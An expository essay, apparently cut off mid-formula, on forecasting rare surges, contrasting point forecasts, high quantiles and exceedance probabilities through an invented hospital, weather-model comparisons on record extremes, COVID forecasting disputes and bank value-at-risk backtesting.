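# Forecasting the tail or forecasting a value: predicting rare surges and entry into high-intensity regimes

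## What can be forecast about a rare surge

Some quantities, such as rainfall, prices, battle deaths, influenza cases and emergency department arrivals, stay near a usual level most of the time and occasionally jump far above it. Meteorologists, economists and epidemiologists have long forecast such quantities, and the people who use their forecasts mostly care about the jumps, because that is when beds or staff run out. A forecaster can predict the value itself, a high value that the outcome will probably stay under, the chance that the outcome will exceed a critical level, or the chance that a long spell of high values is about to begin. All four forecasts can come from the same data and even the same model, but on a given day one may barely change while another quadruples.

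All of these forecasts are summaries of a *predictive distribution*, as *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a survey of forecasting methods, describes them. A predictive distribution is the set of probabilities that a forecaster assigns to every possible outcome, given the information available when the forecast is issued. King, Farrington and colleagues (2022) built one for a UK teaching hospital in *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients*. Their system uses the live records of patients in the emergency department to estimate each patient's probability of admission. It then combines those estimates, with an allowance for patients who have yet to arrive, into a probability for each possible total of admissions over a set number of hours.

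A *point forecast* is a single number that summarizes the whole distribution. It is usually the mean, which is the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, or the median, which has half the probability on either side. The choice matters, but forecasters often leave it unstated. Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that a request for "a prediction" means little unless it specifies which feature of the distribution is wanted.

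A *quantile* is the value that the outcome stays below with a stated probability, such as 95% for the 95% quantile or 50% for the median. For independent observations, the quantile at level 1 − 1/T is the level that the quantity should reach or pass once every T periods on average (Padoan and Rizzelli, 2025, *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold*). With daily data, the quantity should therefore reach or pass the 95% quantile on average one day in twenty, and the 99% quantile one day in a hundred. An *exceedance probability* is the forecast probability that the outcome lies above a chosen threshold. *Lead time* is the time between the forecast and the event.

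### An invented hospital

Suppose a hospital can handle 150 emergency arrivals a day. Arrivals follow a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10 on ordinary days, and one with mean 200 and standard deviation 30 on surge days. Nobody knows in the morning which sort of day it will be, but the forecaster can estimate the probability of a surge. That probability is 5% one week and 20% the next.

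| | Surge chance 5% | Surge chance 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrivals | 101 | 103 |
| Mean arrivals | 105 | 120 |
| 95% quantile of arrivals | 132 | 220 |
| Chance of more than 150 arrivals | 5% | 19% |

Capacity lies five standard deviations above the ordinary mean, so ordinary days almost never exceed it, while about 95% of surge days do. The probability of exceeding capacity is therefore about 0.95 times the surge chance, which gives 4.8% in the better week and 19% in the worse one. The mean is 100 plus the surge chance times the 100 extra patients on a surge day. The median barely changes because ordinary days still hold 80% of the probability in the worse week, which keeps the median about a third of an ordinary standard deviation above 100. The 95% quantile is the level that only 5% of all days exceed. When surge days make up 20% of the total, a quarter of them exceed that level,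 which is 220.

A manager who receives only the median learns what a typical day looks like, and typical days look the same in both weeks. The mean is the right number for ordering a month's gloves, because the total number of patients over many such days is close to the mean times the number of days. But it describes single days poorly, since with a mean of 120, only about one day in eight brings between 110 and 130 patients. The 95% quantile is useful for staffing. If it is 220, a hospital that prepares for 220 arrivals will be short on one day in twenty. The exceedance probability is the chance that the hospital overflows, but it doesn't measure the size of the overflow. It is 19% whether the typical overflow is five patients or a hundred.

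The quantile also has drawbacks. In the quieter week it is 132, well under capacity, although there is nearly a one-in-twenty chance of a day with about 200 patients. It also responds unevenly to changes in the surge chance. It rises only from 119 to 123 when the surge chance goes from 2% to 4%, but from 132 to 200 when the chance goes from 5% to 10%. Doubling the chance again, to 20%, adds only 20 patients. Most of the increase comes as the surge chance passes 5%, because the quantile then crosses the range between the distribution's two humps, where there is very little probability.

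In the example, ordinary days stay the same and only the chance of a surge rises. Real departments may behave differently. Parnass, Levtzion-Korach and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Emergency Department Crowding With Stochastic Population Models*, fitted a model to five years of minute-by-minute records from an emergency department and found that a 10% increase in arrivals triples the probability of overcrowding. Anyone who knew this relationship could get much of the warning from a forecast of average arrivals. How useful such a forecast is elsewhere depends on whether a real surge happens as it does in the invented hospital or as it does in that department, which is an empirical question.

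### One curve, two readings

The cumulative distribution function, written F, gives, for each number, the probability that arrivals stay at or below it. As the number increases, F climbs from 0 to 1 and never falls. In the week with the 20% surge chance, F rises steeply to about 0.8 around 100 arrivals, stays nearly flat for a while, and then climbs slowly to 1 through the surge range.

To get the exceedance probability, start at 150 on the horizontal axis, go up to the curve, read off 0.81 and subtract it from 1. To get the 95% quantile, start at 0.95 on the vertical axis, go across to the curve and drop down to 220. Because the curve never falls, it reaches the height 0.95 to the right of a threshold t exactly when it is still below 0.95 at t. In symbols, with q for the 95% quantile:

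q > t exactly when F(t) < 0.95, which is to say exactly when 1 − F(t) > 0.05.

The 95% quantile lies above the threshold exactly when the chance of exceeding the threshold is above 5%. In the hospital example, the quantile reaches the threshold of 150 when the chance of a surge is about 5.25%, because the chance of exceeding 150 is then 5%.

The same argument holds for any quantile level, not just 95%, and for any distribution. Warning when the α-quantile is above the threshold is the same as warning when the probability of exceeding the threshold is above 1 − α. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, use this to design weather warnings at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, choosing α by weighing the harm of a missed event against that of a needless warning.

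A quantile warning and a probability warning at matching levels therefore go off on the same days if both come from one predictive distribution. Separately fitted models can disagree, but then the difference comes from the models. The user sees different numbers, though. At a surge chance of 6%, the hospital's 95% quantile is already 171 and its exceedance probability is 5.7%. At a surge chance of 20%, the quantile is only somewhat higher, at 220, while the probability has more than tripled to 19%.

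### Surges that last

A surge in the invented hospital lasts at most a day, but many real surges persist. Forecasters call this a *high-intensity regime*, a lasting state in which values stay far above their usual level. The *onset* is the change from an ordinary state to this regime, as distinct from already being in it.

Forecasting entry into a high-intensity regime requires deciding where the regime begins. Gurjar and Camp (2026), in *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series*, did so for a university computer network. An IDS, or intrusion detection system, inspects traffic and raises an alert whenever something looks like an attack. The university's system raised 251 million alerts, averaging about 4,300 a minute and peaking above 104,000. Gurjar and Camp counted alerts minute by minute, smoothed the counts, and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the smoothed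 counts in the training period. They forecast whether the smoothed count will reach that threshold at any time in the next 30 minutes.

A definition like this fixes the *base rate*, how often the event happens over the whole record. By construction, about 5% of the training minutes are at or above the threshold. The share of minutes followed by such a minute within half an hour must be larger, because the half hour before each burst also counts. The definition includes minutes when a burst is already under way, so it mixes onsets with continuations. A persistence forecast, which assumes that the next period will be like the present one, gets many continuations right without any skill at predicting onsets.

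### Checking forecasts against events

A good probability forecast has two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, the hospital should overflow on about 20% of the mornings when the forecaster gives a 20% chance of overflow. *Discrimination* is how well the forecast separates cases that become events from those that do not.

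A forecast can have calibration without discrimination, or the reverse. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei, 2023) uses the best constant forecast as its reference, which for a yes-or-no event is the base rate. This forecast is calibrated but has no discrimination. If a hospital overflows on 6% of days, forecasting 6% every morning doesn't help it tell which days will overflow. Conversely, a forecaster who says 2% before every overflow and 1% before every other day discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. Anyone with a record of past forecasts and outcomes can fix this by relabelling the probabilities, but relabelling can't help the forecaster who says 6% every day. Loveday and colleagues describe a milder calibration fault in a thunderstorm system whose probabilities were too high over the tropical seas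 north of Australia. The Bureau set out to correct it by changing the calibration step.

The AUC, a common measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen event received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. *Forecasting Mortality Associated Emergency Department Crowding with LightGBM and Time Series Data* tested forecasts of afternoon crowding at a large Nordic emergency department, where occupancy above 90% had been associated with more deaths within ten days. The AUC was 0.82 when the model ran at 11 a.m. and up to 0.79 when it ran at 8 a.m., so forecasting three hours earlier reduced discrimination only slightly. The AUC does not measure calibration, because the ROC curve, whose area it measures, stays the same under any change to the forecasts that preserves their order, as *Evaluating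 Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) notes.

Once a forecast becomes a warning, every case falls into one of four boxes. Suppose that over 1,000 mornings the invented hospital has a 5% surge chance on 900 and a 20% surge chance on 100, that the forecaster knows which is which, and that the hospital issues a warning on the 100. The expected counts are:

| | More than 150 arrivals | 150 or fewer | Total |
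|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 19 (hits) | 81 (false alarms) | 100 |
| No warning | 43 (misses) | 857 (correct negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 62 | 938 | 1,000 |

The *hit rate* is the share of overflows that the hospital warned of, 19 out of 62, or 31%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of mornings without an overflow on which it gave a warning, 81 out of 938, or about 9%. *Precision* is the share of warnings that an overflow followed, 19 out of 100. The forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, but the hospital still misses about two overflows in three, because most of them come on the far more numerous mornings that looked quiet. About four warnings in five are not followed by an overflow.

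The share of correct calls is a poor measure of how well a forecast predicts rare surges. The hospital that issues warnings is right on 876 days, while one that never warns is right on 938. The *Forecast Verification Glossary* from NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, explains that correct negatives dominate the table when events are rare.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate, and people easily confuse it with the false-alarm rate. The forecast-verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research body, gives an invented year of rain forecasts with 82 hits, 38 false alarms, 23 misses and 222 correct negatives. The hit rate is 78%, the false-alarm rate 15% and precision 68%. The guide also defines a similarly named "false alarm *ratio*", which is one minus precision, or 32%. It rained on 29% of days that year. With the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, precision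 for an event that happens on 5% of days would be 22%. Forecasters who are just as good at telling events from non-events will have much lower precision on a rare surge than on rain.

Computing counts like these requires a warning rule, but forecasters often want to grade the forecast itself. A *proper scoring rule* is a penalty for probability forecasts whose expected value is lowest when forecasters state what they truly believe. One example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1. A *consistent scoring function* is a penalty for single-number forecasts whose expected value is lowest when the forecast is the requested feature of the distribution. Squared error therefore suits the mean, and absolute error suits the median (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015, *Forecaster's Dilemma*).

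A hospital with a fixed number of beds still has to choose which forecast to watch each morning: the point forecast, the high quantile, the probability of exceeding 150, or the probability that a surge is about to begin. Which gives the best warning, and under what conditions?

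## Point forecasts and what their scores reward

Organisations in almost every field still issue single-number forecasts, and the score used to grade them determines which number a sensible forecaster will report. Weather researchers mostly use squared error, which Gneiting found in 58 of the 63 forecasting papers that *Monthly Weather Review* published in 2008. Businesses tend to prefer absolute percentage error, the most popular measure in three of the four company surveys he collected.

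### Why squared error gives the mean and absolute error the median

Suppose the outcome Y has mean m and the forecaster must name one number, x. Write the error Y − x as (Y − m) + (m − x), square it and take the average:

E(Y − x)² = E(Y − m)² + 2(m − x)·E(Y − m) + (m − x)²

The middle term vanishes because m is the mean, so the average of Y − m is zero. The first term is the variance of the outcome, which does not depend on x. The last term is zero only when x equals m. The mean therefore has the lowest expected squared error, and a forecast that differs from the mean by d has an expected squared error d² higher.

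The median minimizes expected absolute error. Raising a forecast by one patient increases the error by one if the outcome lies below the forecast and reduces it by one if the outcome lies above, so raising it helps as long as more than half of the probability lies above. How far above the outcomes lie makes no difference, so a surge to 2,000 patients affects the median no more than a surge to 200. The pinball loss penalizes errors unevenly, and the best forecast becomes a high quantile when forecasts that are too low are penalized much more than those that are too high.

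In the invented hospital's worse week, when the chance of a surge is 20%, the expected scores are:

| Number forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 103 (median) | 2,140 | 26 |
| 120 (mean) | 1,860 | 32 |
| 150 (capacity) | 2,760 | 50 |

A forecaster graded on squared error should report the mean, 120, and one graded on absolute error should report the median, 103. Either would expect a worse score for reporting 150, the only number in the table at which the hospital runs out of room. The mean reaches 150 only when the chance of a surge is 50%, and the median only when it is about 53%. A manager who opens extra beds only when the point forecast exceeds capacity would therefore open none on a morning with a 45% chance of a surge.

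A well-informed forecaster can lose to a poorly informed one if the judge uses a score the forecaster did not have in mind. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared a forecaster who knew the true process, and reported the true mean each day, with a "pessimist" who always forecast 0.05. The informed forecaster won on squared error, 5.07 to 7.61. The pessimist won on absolute error, 0.96 to 0.97, and its absolute percentage error was about 18 times better. In conflict forecasting, a benchmark that always predicts zero deaths can score well for much the same reason. The informed forecaster lost on the absolute and percentage errors because the mean was the wrong feature of the distribution to report for those scores. Reporting the median, which in this process is 0.455 times the mean, would have reduced the absolute error to 0.86. Gneiting recommends either telling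 forecasters the score in advance or asking them for a named feature and grading them with a score that suits it.

### The double penalty

Scores also penalise bad timing, which discourages forecasts of surges. Suppose that 100 extra patients arrive on Wednesday but the forecaster had predicted them for Thursday. Wednesday's forecast is 100 too low and Thursday's is 100 too high, so the squared errors add up to 20,000. A flat forecast of an ordinary week is wrong only on Wednesday, so its total is half as large, 10,000, even though it gave the manager no warning of the surge. Meteorologists call this the *double penalty*, because a misplaced event counts as both a miss and a false alarm.

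A forecaster who knows this will hedge. Suppose a surge of exactly 100 extra patients is certain to come on one of five days, all equally likely. Under squared error, picking one day means a four-in-five chance of scoring 20,000, for an expected score of 16,000. Forecasting no surge scores 10,000. Adding 20 patients to every day scores 80² + 4 × 20² = 8,000, the lowest possible expected score. With a baseline of 100 patients a day, this forecast is 120 patients every day, which won't be the actual number on any of them. The hospital is certain to overflow, but its manager sees five numbers comfortably under capacity. Under absolute error, forecasting no surge scores best, with 100 against an expected 160 for each of the other two forecasts.

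### Smoothing in learned weather models

With physics-based weather models the double penalty was mostly a nuisance at grading time. It matters more for machine-learned models, because engineers often train them by adjusting the model until its squared error is as low as possible, and the penalty then shapes the forecasts themselves. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a short proof. Take a quantity with mean zero and variance 1, and a forecast with standard deviation s whose correlation with the truth is ρ. The expected squared error is

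s² + 1 − 2sρ,

which is lowest at s = ρ. If the correlation is 0.6, a forecast with realistic swings scores 0.8, a flat forecast scores 1, and a forecast whose swings are 60% of their real size scores 0.64. Below a correlation of 0.5, the realistic forecast does worse than the flat one.

Small weather features are harder to predict than large ones, so training flattens them most. They also cost more to misplace. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* contains a formula for this: a feature of amplitude A, displaced by an angle Δθ, adds a squared error of A²[1 − cos(ℓΔθ)], where ℓ is the number of such waves that would fit around the globe. By this formula, a 50 km displacement costs about 1,300 times as much for a storm system with a wavelength of 200 km as for a planetary wave of 8,000 km with the same amplitude. (*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) puts the ratio at 1,600,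 using an approximation that holds only for small shifts.)

For example, GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind, produced a forecast of the February 2022 winter storm Eunice that was too weak and too smooth three and a half days ahead. Its grid points are about 28 km apart, but Subich and colleagues found that its forecasts had realistic variation only at scales above about 1,250 km. They changed the training penalty so that one part measures whether the forecast varies by the right amount at each scale and another whether the pattern lines up with reality. With this change, weakening a storm no longer reduces the penalty for misplacing it. About 26 GPU-days of further training improved the effective resolution to 160 km, along with forecasts of tropical cyclone strength and extreme surface winds. The architecture stayed the same, so most of the smoothing must have come from the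 original training penalty.

Extreme rain seems to follow the pattern, though the evidence is limited to single runs of four hand-picked events. Huang (2026), in *Evaluating AI Weather Models for Crisis Detection*, compared three learned models with GFS, the American physics-based model, on these events, all disasters from 2024. In forecasts made three days before the Nepal floods, where mountains concentrated the rain, the learned models' highest rainfall was between 1% and 32% of the observed peak. For the much broader winter storms over England and Wales, it was between 58% and 89%. GFS's highest rainfall was at least 97% of the observed peak in both cases.

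### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues ran a much larger test in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), first circulated as *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025). They used ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), to find the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind of 1979–2017 for each calendar month in every quarter-degree land cell outside Antarctica. They then collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records: 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. The test compared GraphCast and two other learned models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics run.

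Over all cases, the learned models mostly beat HRES. On record-breaking events alone, HRES beat all of them at nearly every lead time, by the most in the first few days, and the result was the same in 2018. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated their intensity, and their error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have a soft ceiling near the most extreme weather in their training data, whereas physical equations have no such limit.

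The straight line is weaker evidence than it looks. In the hospital's worse week, a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the odds reports a mean of 120. That forecast is 80 too low on the average surge day and 130 too low on a day with 250 arrivals. The error grows one for one with the size of the surge, and extrapolation plays no part in it. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) make the same point about weather in *Beyond the record*: even an ideal forecast of the mean underpredicts cases selected for being extreme. HRES forecasts one physically possible future, which may overshoot, rather than a mean. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that when a heat record was broken, HRES was above the average of ECMWF's own ensemble more than 80% of the time. An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts from slightly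 different starting conditions, whose spread approximates the predictive distribution. HRES thus has a much smaller error on records than the mean of an ensemble built on the same physics, so at least part of its advantage comes from forecasting a single possible future instead of a mean.

Scoring only the extreme cases favours forecasts that run high, so Zhang and colleagues added checks. The best one compares precision with hit rate while raising or lowering all of a model's forecasts by the same number of standard deviations, which should help a model whose only fault is muted forecasts. HRES still did better than the learned models. I would give this result more weight than the error on records, but Zhang and colleagues scored HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis and the main learned models against ERA5. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme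 Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) used one reference for all the models. They turned each model's 2020 forecasts into predictive distributions by the same statistical procedure and found that GraphCast and FuXi carried more information about extremes than HRES in most settings, including at record thresholds. They fitted the procedure to the same year they scored, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contain, which is more than a user could have extracted at the time.

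Newer learned models produce ensembles, and their developers train them to match the predictive distribution. WeatherNext 2, for example, is trained on the CRPS, which adds up the Brier score over all thresholds. In a test on record heat, two of these models outperformed the ECMWF ensemble, although Zhang and colleagues had expected such models to struggle beyond the record as well, since they learn from the same history. Wessel and colleagues tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen on the heat of 2022. Three days ahead, the models' Brier scores for record heat were 24% and 21% better than the ECMWF ensemble's. Of the records that occurred, 39–45% were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. When London broke its record on 19 July 2022, the temperature was above every ECMWF member even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier.

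A standard statistical correction closed some of that gap by reducing the ECMWF ensemble's share of missed records to 9–16%, but the corrected ensemble predicted about 40% more records than occurred. The comparison also depends a good deal on the reference data. Against ERA5, the learned ensembles lost most of their advantage, and at some lead times the ECMWF ensemble had the better Brier score for records. Against 5,778 weather stations, the learned ensembles again did better, by 7–19%, but about half of the station records were still hotter than all of their members.

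Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles on cold and wind as well as heat. The learned ensembles beat the ECMWF ensemble at almost every lead time for heat and cold, and their advantage for heat grew as the threshold moved further beyond the old record. Their advantage for wind shrank as the threshold moved further beyond the record and as lead time increased, so I would still worry about extrapolation for wind.

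### Means that no sample can pin down

A forecaster can estimate mean temperature or mean hospital arrivals from a few years of records. In *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) argue that the same is not true of pandemics. Their paper was one side of a dispute in the *International Journal of Forecasting* during the first year of COVID-19. It concerns *fat-tailed* quantities, for which the probability of exceeding x shrinks only about as fast as x to the power −α. The smaller the tail exponent α, the more likely extreme values are.

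Taleb and colleagues give α = 1.13 for the "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the cases account for four fifths of the total. In such a distribution, the largest fraction p of outcomes contributes a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the mean, so the largest millionth contributes about a fifth. A sample of 100,000 usually contains none of these outcomes, so its average is usually too low, and it jumps when one appears. Taleb and colleagues estimate that it takes 10¹⁴ observations to match the reliability of an average of 30 normally distributed ones. When α is 1 or less, there is no finite mean to estimate, and Cirillo and Taleb estimated an α below 1 for deaths in 72 historical epidemics.

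Epidemic case counts can have fat tails because cases multiply. The number of cases is e^R times the starting number, where R is the total growth over the period. If uncertainty about R follows an exponential distribution with rate λ, the number of cases has a fat tail with exponent λ, so modest uncertainty about growth becomes very large uncertainty about cases.

The best part of the argument by Taleb and colleagues is that people can act sensibly without forecasting the outcome. The tail exponent is fairly stable across random subsets of 30 of the 72 epidemics, so a government can know that a new disease belongs to a dangerous class long before it knows how many people will die. Similarly, the Dutch build dykes for extreme sea levels and pay little attention to the average. Stopping an epidemic's growth is also easiest at the start, when there is least data.

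Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020), in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, begin with the record of past forecasts. Officials in New York planned for up to 140,000 hospital beds, which an earlier version by Ioannidis and colleagues compares with the 18,569 people in hospital on 10 April 2020. A model from Massachusetts General Hospital predicted over 23,000 deaths within a month of Georgia's reopening, and 896 people died. They agree that nobody should summarise a skewed distribution with one number. They recommend that modellers produce a full predictive distribution, keep revising it as data arrive, and forecast the harms of the response as well as those of the disease.

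Their strongest objection is that a long lockdown, unlike a seat belt, is expensive and can do harm. Hospitals that cleared their wards for a wave that mostly never came lost patients with heart attacks who stayed at home. Ioannidis and colleagues also ask whether a government should prepare for an event with a 0.1% chance or one with a 0.001% chance, and at what price. Anyone who uses a high quantile has to answer the same question.

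They also object that the 72 epidemics are the famous ones and leave out thousands of smaller, forgotten outbreaks. Taleb and colleagues reply that they study only events with more than 1,000 deaths, and that randomly deleting events barely changes the exponent. This deals with the millions of tiny outbreaks below the cutoff, but is less convincing for forgotten outbreaks that killed a few thousand people. Those gaps aren't random, because smaller events are more likely to be missing from the historical record, and this makes the tail look fatter than it is. The failed forecasts are imperfect evidence too, because people changed their behaviour after hearing them.

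Neither side defends the point forecast, but they differ over what should replace it. Andrew Gelman, a statistician who discussed both papers in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), wrote that "point forecasts are close to useless, and distributional forecasts are really hard". Later evidence supports his claim that distributional forecasts are hard. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases by 24 teams. During the growth phases of three waves, fewer than half of the outcomes fell inside intervals that should have contained 95% of them. In *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*, about two thirds of the models failed to beat a baseline that assumed no change in case numbers. That comparison used absolute percentage error, the score on which Gneiting's pessimist did well, so it may be somewhat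 unfair to models that predicted growth.

### Where the mean is the right target

The mean is the right forecast when the cost is proportional to the quantity, as with the hospital's gloves, because the expected cost then depends only on the mean. Means can also be added across days. With a 20% chance of a surge every day, the expected number of patients over 30 days is 30 × 120 = 3,600, whether or not surge days come in clusters. Adding the daily medians gives about 3,100, so a hospital that budgeted that way would be short of supplies for about 500 patients in an average month. The mean is the wrong forecast for overflow, since the 151st patient of the day costs far more than the 149th, and it is of little use for pandemic deaths, where nobody can estimate it.

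Clustering does affect how far a single month's total can be from the budget. If daily surges are independent, the monthly total has a standard deviation of about 240 and will usually be between 3,100 and 4,100. If a surge instead lasts the whole month, about 3,000 patients arrive in four months out of five and about 6,000 in the fifth. A budget of 3,600 is still right on average, but it is about 600 patients too high in four months out of five and about 2,400 too low in the fifth.

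## Forecasting a high quantile, within and beyond the record

A manager who plans for bad days can ask for a high quantile instead of a mean or median. Forecasters usually fit one by replacing squared error with the *pinball loss*, the consistent scoring function for a quantile. For a 95% quantile forecast q and an outcome y, the penalty is

0.95 × (y − q) if y is above q, and 0.05 × (q − y) if y is below it.

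In the invented hospital's better week, when the chance of a surge is 5%, the 95% quantile is 132. With that forecast, the quantile loss is 0.95 × 88 = 83.6 on a day with 220 arrivals and 0.05 × 32 = 1.6 on a day with 100. Each patient above the forecast adds 19 times as much to the loss as each patient short of it.

The expected penalty is lowest at the quantile, which follows from moving q up a little. For every patient added to q, the penalty falls by 0.95 if the outcome lies above q and rises by 0.05 if it lies below. With F as the cumulative distribution function, the expected change per patient is

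0.05 × F(q) − 0.95 × (1 − F(q)) = F(q) − 0.95.

Raising the forecast therefore lowers the expected loss while F(q) is below 0.95 and increases it once F(q) is above 0.95. The best forecast is the 95% quantile, where F(q) equals 0.95. The same reasoning applies to any other level, and at the 50% level the loss is half the absolute error.

In the worse week, when the chance of a surge is 20%, a forecaster who kept last week's 132 would have an expected pinball loss of 14.2. The expected loss would be 11.6 for forecasting the capacity of 150 and 5.9 for forecasting the true quantile of 220. Under squared error, the same forecaster's best forecast was 120.

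### Fitting quantiles to past cases

*Quantile regression* fits a line to past data, as ordinary regression does, but chooses the line with the lowest total pinball loss. A hospital could fit a 95% line that predicts daily arrivals from the previous day's number of positive flu tests, and arrivals would be above the line on about 5% of past days. Economists use this method to forecast growth-at-risk, a low quantile of future economic growth.

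A neural network trained with the pinball loss can replace the line with a flexible curve. As with the median, a past day's influence on the fit doesn't depend on its distance from the curve, so one extreme observation can't move the curve far.

A *quantile forest* estimates quantiles without using the pinball loss. It grows several hundred decision trees on random samples of the record, and each tree sorts past days into small groups of similar days. For a new day, the forest weights each past day by how often the two land in the same group. The weighted past outcomes form a predictive distribution, from which the forecaster can read any quantile.

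Quantiles fitted separately can contradict each other. Suppose the 90% line for arrivals is 110 plus 2 per positive flu test, and the 95% line is 120 plus 1.5 per test. With 10 positive tests, the lines give 130 and 135. With 30 they give 170 and 165, so the level that arrivals should exceed on one day in twenty is lower than the level for one day in ten, which is impossible. Such crossings are most common where data are thin, which includes the unusual days that matter most for warnings. Forecasters can sort the fitted values into the right order, or build a network that outputs the gaps between successive quantiles and keeps them positive. A quantile forest has no crossings, because all its quantiles come from one distribution.

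### Value-at-risk and the counting of breaches

Banks have forecast a high quantile every day for decades. *Value-at-risk* at 99% is the 99% quantile of the daily loss, which a bank's trading positions should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Regulators check whether banks report this figure honestly by counting *exceptions*, the days on which the loss exceeded the forecast. Under US rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), banks had to count exceptions every quarter over the previous 250 business days.

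The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international standards that national regulators adapt, sets out what should follow from the count in the backtesting chapter of its *Internal models approach*. Banks count exceptions once with the actual daily result and once with the result they would have had by holding the previous evening's positions unchanged, and the larger count applies. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions in 250 days. Up to four leave a bank in the green zone, where the multiplier on its capital requirement stays at 1.50. Five to nine put it in the amber zone, where the multiplier rises with the count from 1.70 to 1.92. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier is 2.00 and the supervisor may forbid the model.

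Individual trading desks get more leeway. A desk loses the right to use its own model after more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, both nearly five times the expected number.

The zones exist because 250 days is a short record for an event that should happen on 1% of days. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* shows that rejecting every model with five or more exceptions would reject 10.8% of accurate models. This rule would still accept 43.9% of models with exceptions on 2% of days, twice the proper rate, and 12.8% of models with exceptions on 3% of days. Raising the cut-off to seven would reject only 1.4% of accurate models but accept 37.5% of models with a 3% rate. No cut-off makes both errors rare, so the Committee uses a middle zone in which supervisors ask for more information.

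These odds assume that exceptions are independent, and the count ignores their timing. Ten exceptions put a bank in the same zone whether they are spread over a year or fall in a single fortnight, although the fortnight suggests a model that adjusts too slowly when markets become volatile. A bank could even achieve a perfect 1% exception rate without forecasting anything, by reporting an absurdly high figure on 99 days and, on the hundredth, a figure so low that the result is certain to be worse. That bank would score very badly under the pinball loss because of its 99 useless forecasts.

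The count of exceptions also doesn't depend on their size. A loss just above value-at-risk and a loss ten times as large each count as one exception, because a quantile depends only on how often outcomes exceed it. Suppose the invented hospital has a 4% chance of a surge. Its 95% quantile is 123 patients, because surge days fill four of the top five percentage points and the busiest ordinary days fill the fifth. If surge days brought 400 patients instead of 200, the quantile would still be 123.

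### Expected shortfall

*Expected shortfall* accounts for how far outcomes exceed the quantile. At the 95% level, it is the average outcome over the worst 5% of cases. For the hospital with a 4% surge chance, it is 185 patients when surge days bring about 200 and 345 when they bring about 400. In the better week of the running example, the expected shortfall is 200, far above the 95% quantile of 132. In the worse week, the expected shortfall is 238 and the quantile is 220.

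The capital chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* bases a bank's capital requirement on expected shortfall at 97.5%, calibrated to the worst 12 months for its current positions in a record going back to at least 2007. For normally distributed losses, expected shortfall at 97.5% is 2.34 standard deviations and value-at-risk at 99% is 2.33, so the choice of measure matters mainly for portfolios with fatter tails. The tests described above still use value-at-risk, so counting a bank's exceptions doesn't directly test the expected shortfall that determines its capital. Adoption of the new framework is slow. The European Commission has postponed it by three years to see what the United States and Britain do (Reuters, *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards*, 2026), and the US proposal has no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing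 from US Basel III proposal*, 2026).

Forecasts of expected shortfall are hard to grade because expected shortfall alone is not *elicitable*, meaning that no score makes the correct value the unique best forecast on average. Suppose ward A receives exactly 100 patients every day, while ward B receives 200 on 2.5% of days and none on the rest. In both wards, the worst 5% of days average 100 patients. In ward C, each day follows the pattern of A or B with equal probability. Its worst 5% of days average 125 patients, because they consist of the 1.25% of days with 200 patients and another 3.75% with 100.

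If expected shortfall were the best forecast under some score, 100 would have the lowest expected score in both wards A and B. Any forecast's expected score in ward C is the average of its expected scores in A and B, so 100 would be the best forecast there too. But the expected shortfall in ward C is 125, so no such score exists.

The problem disappears if the forecaster reports the quantile too. For a 95% quantile q, take the quantity

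q + max(Y − q, 0) / 0.05.

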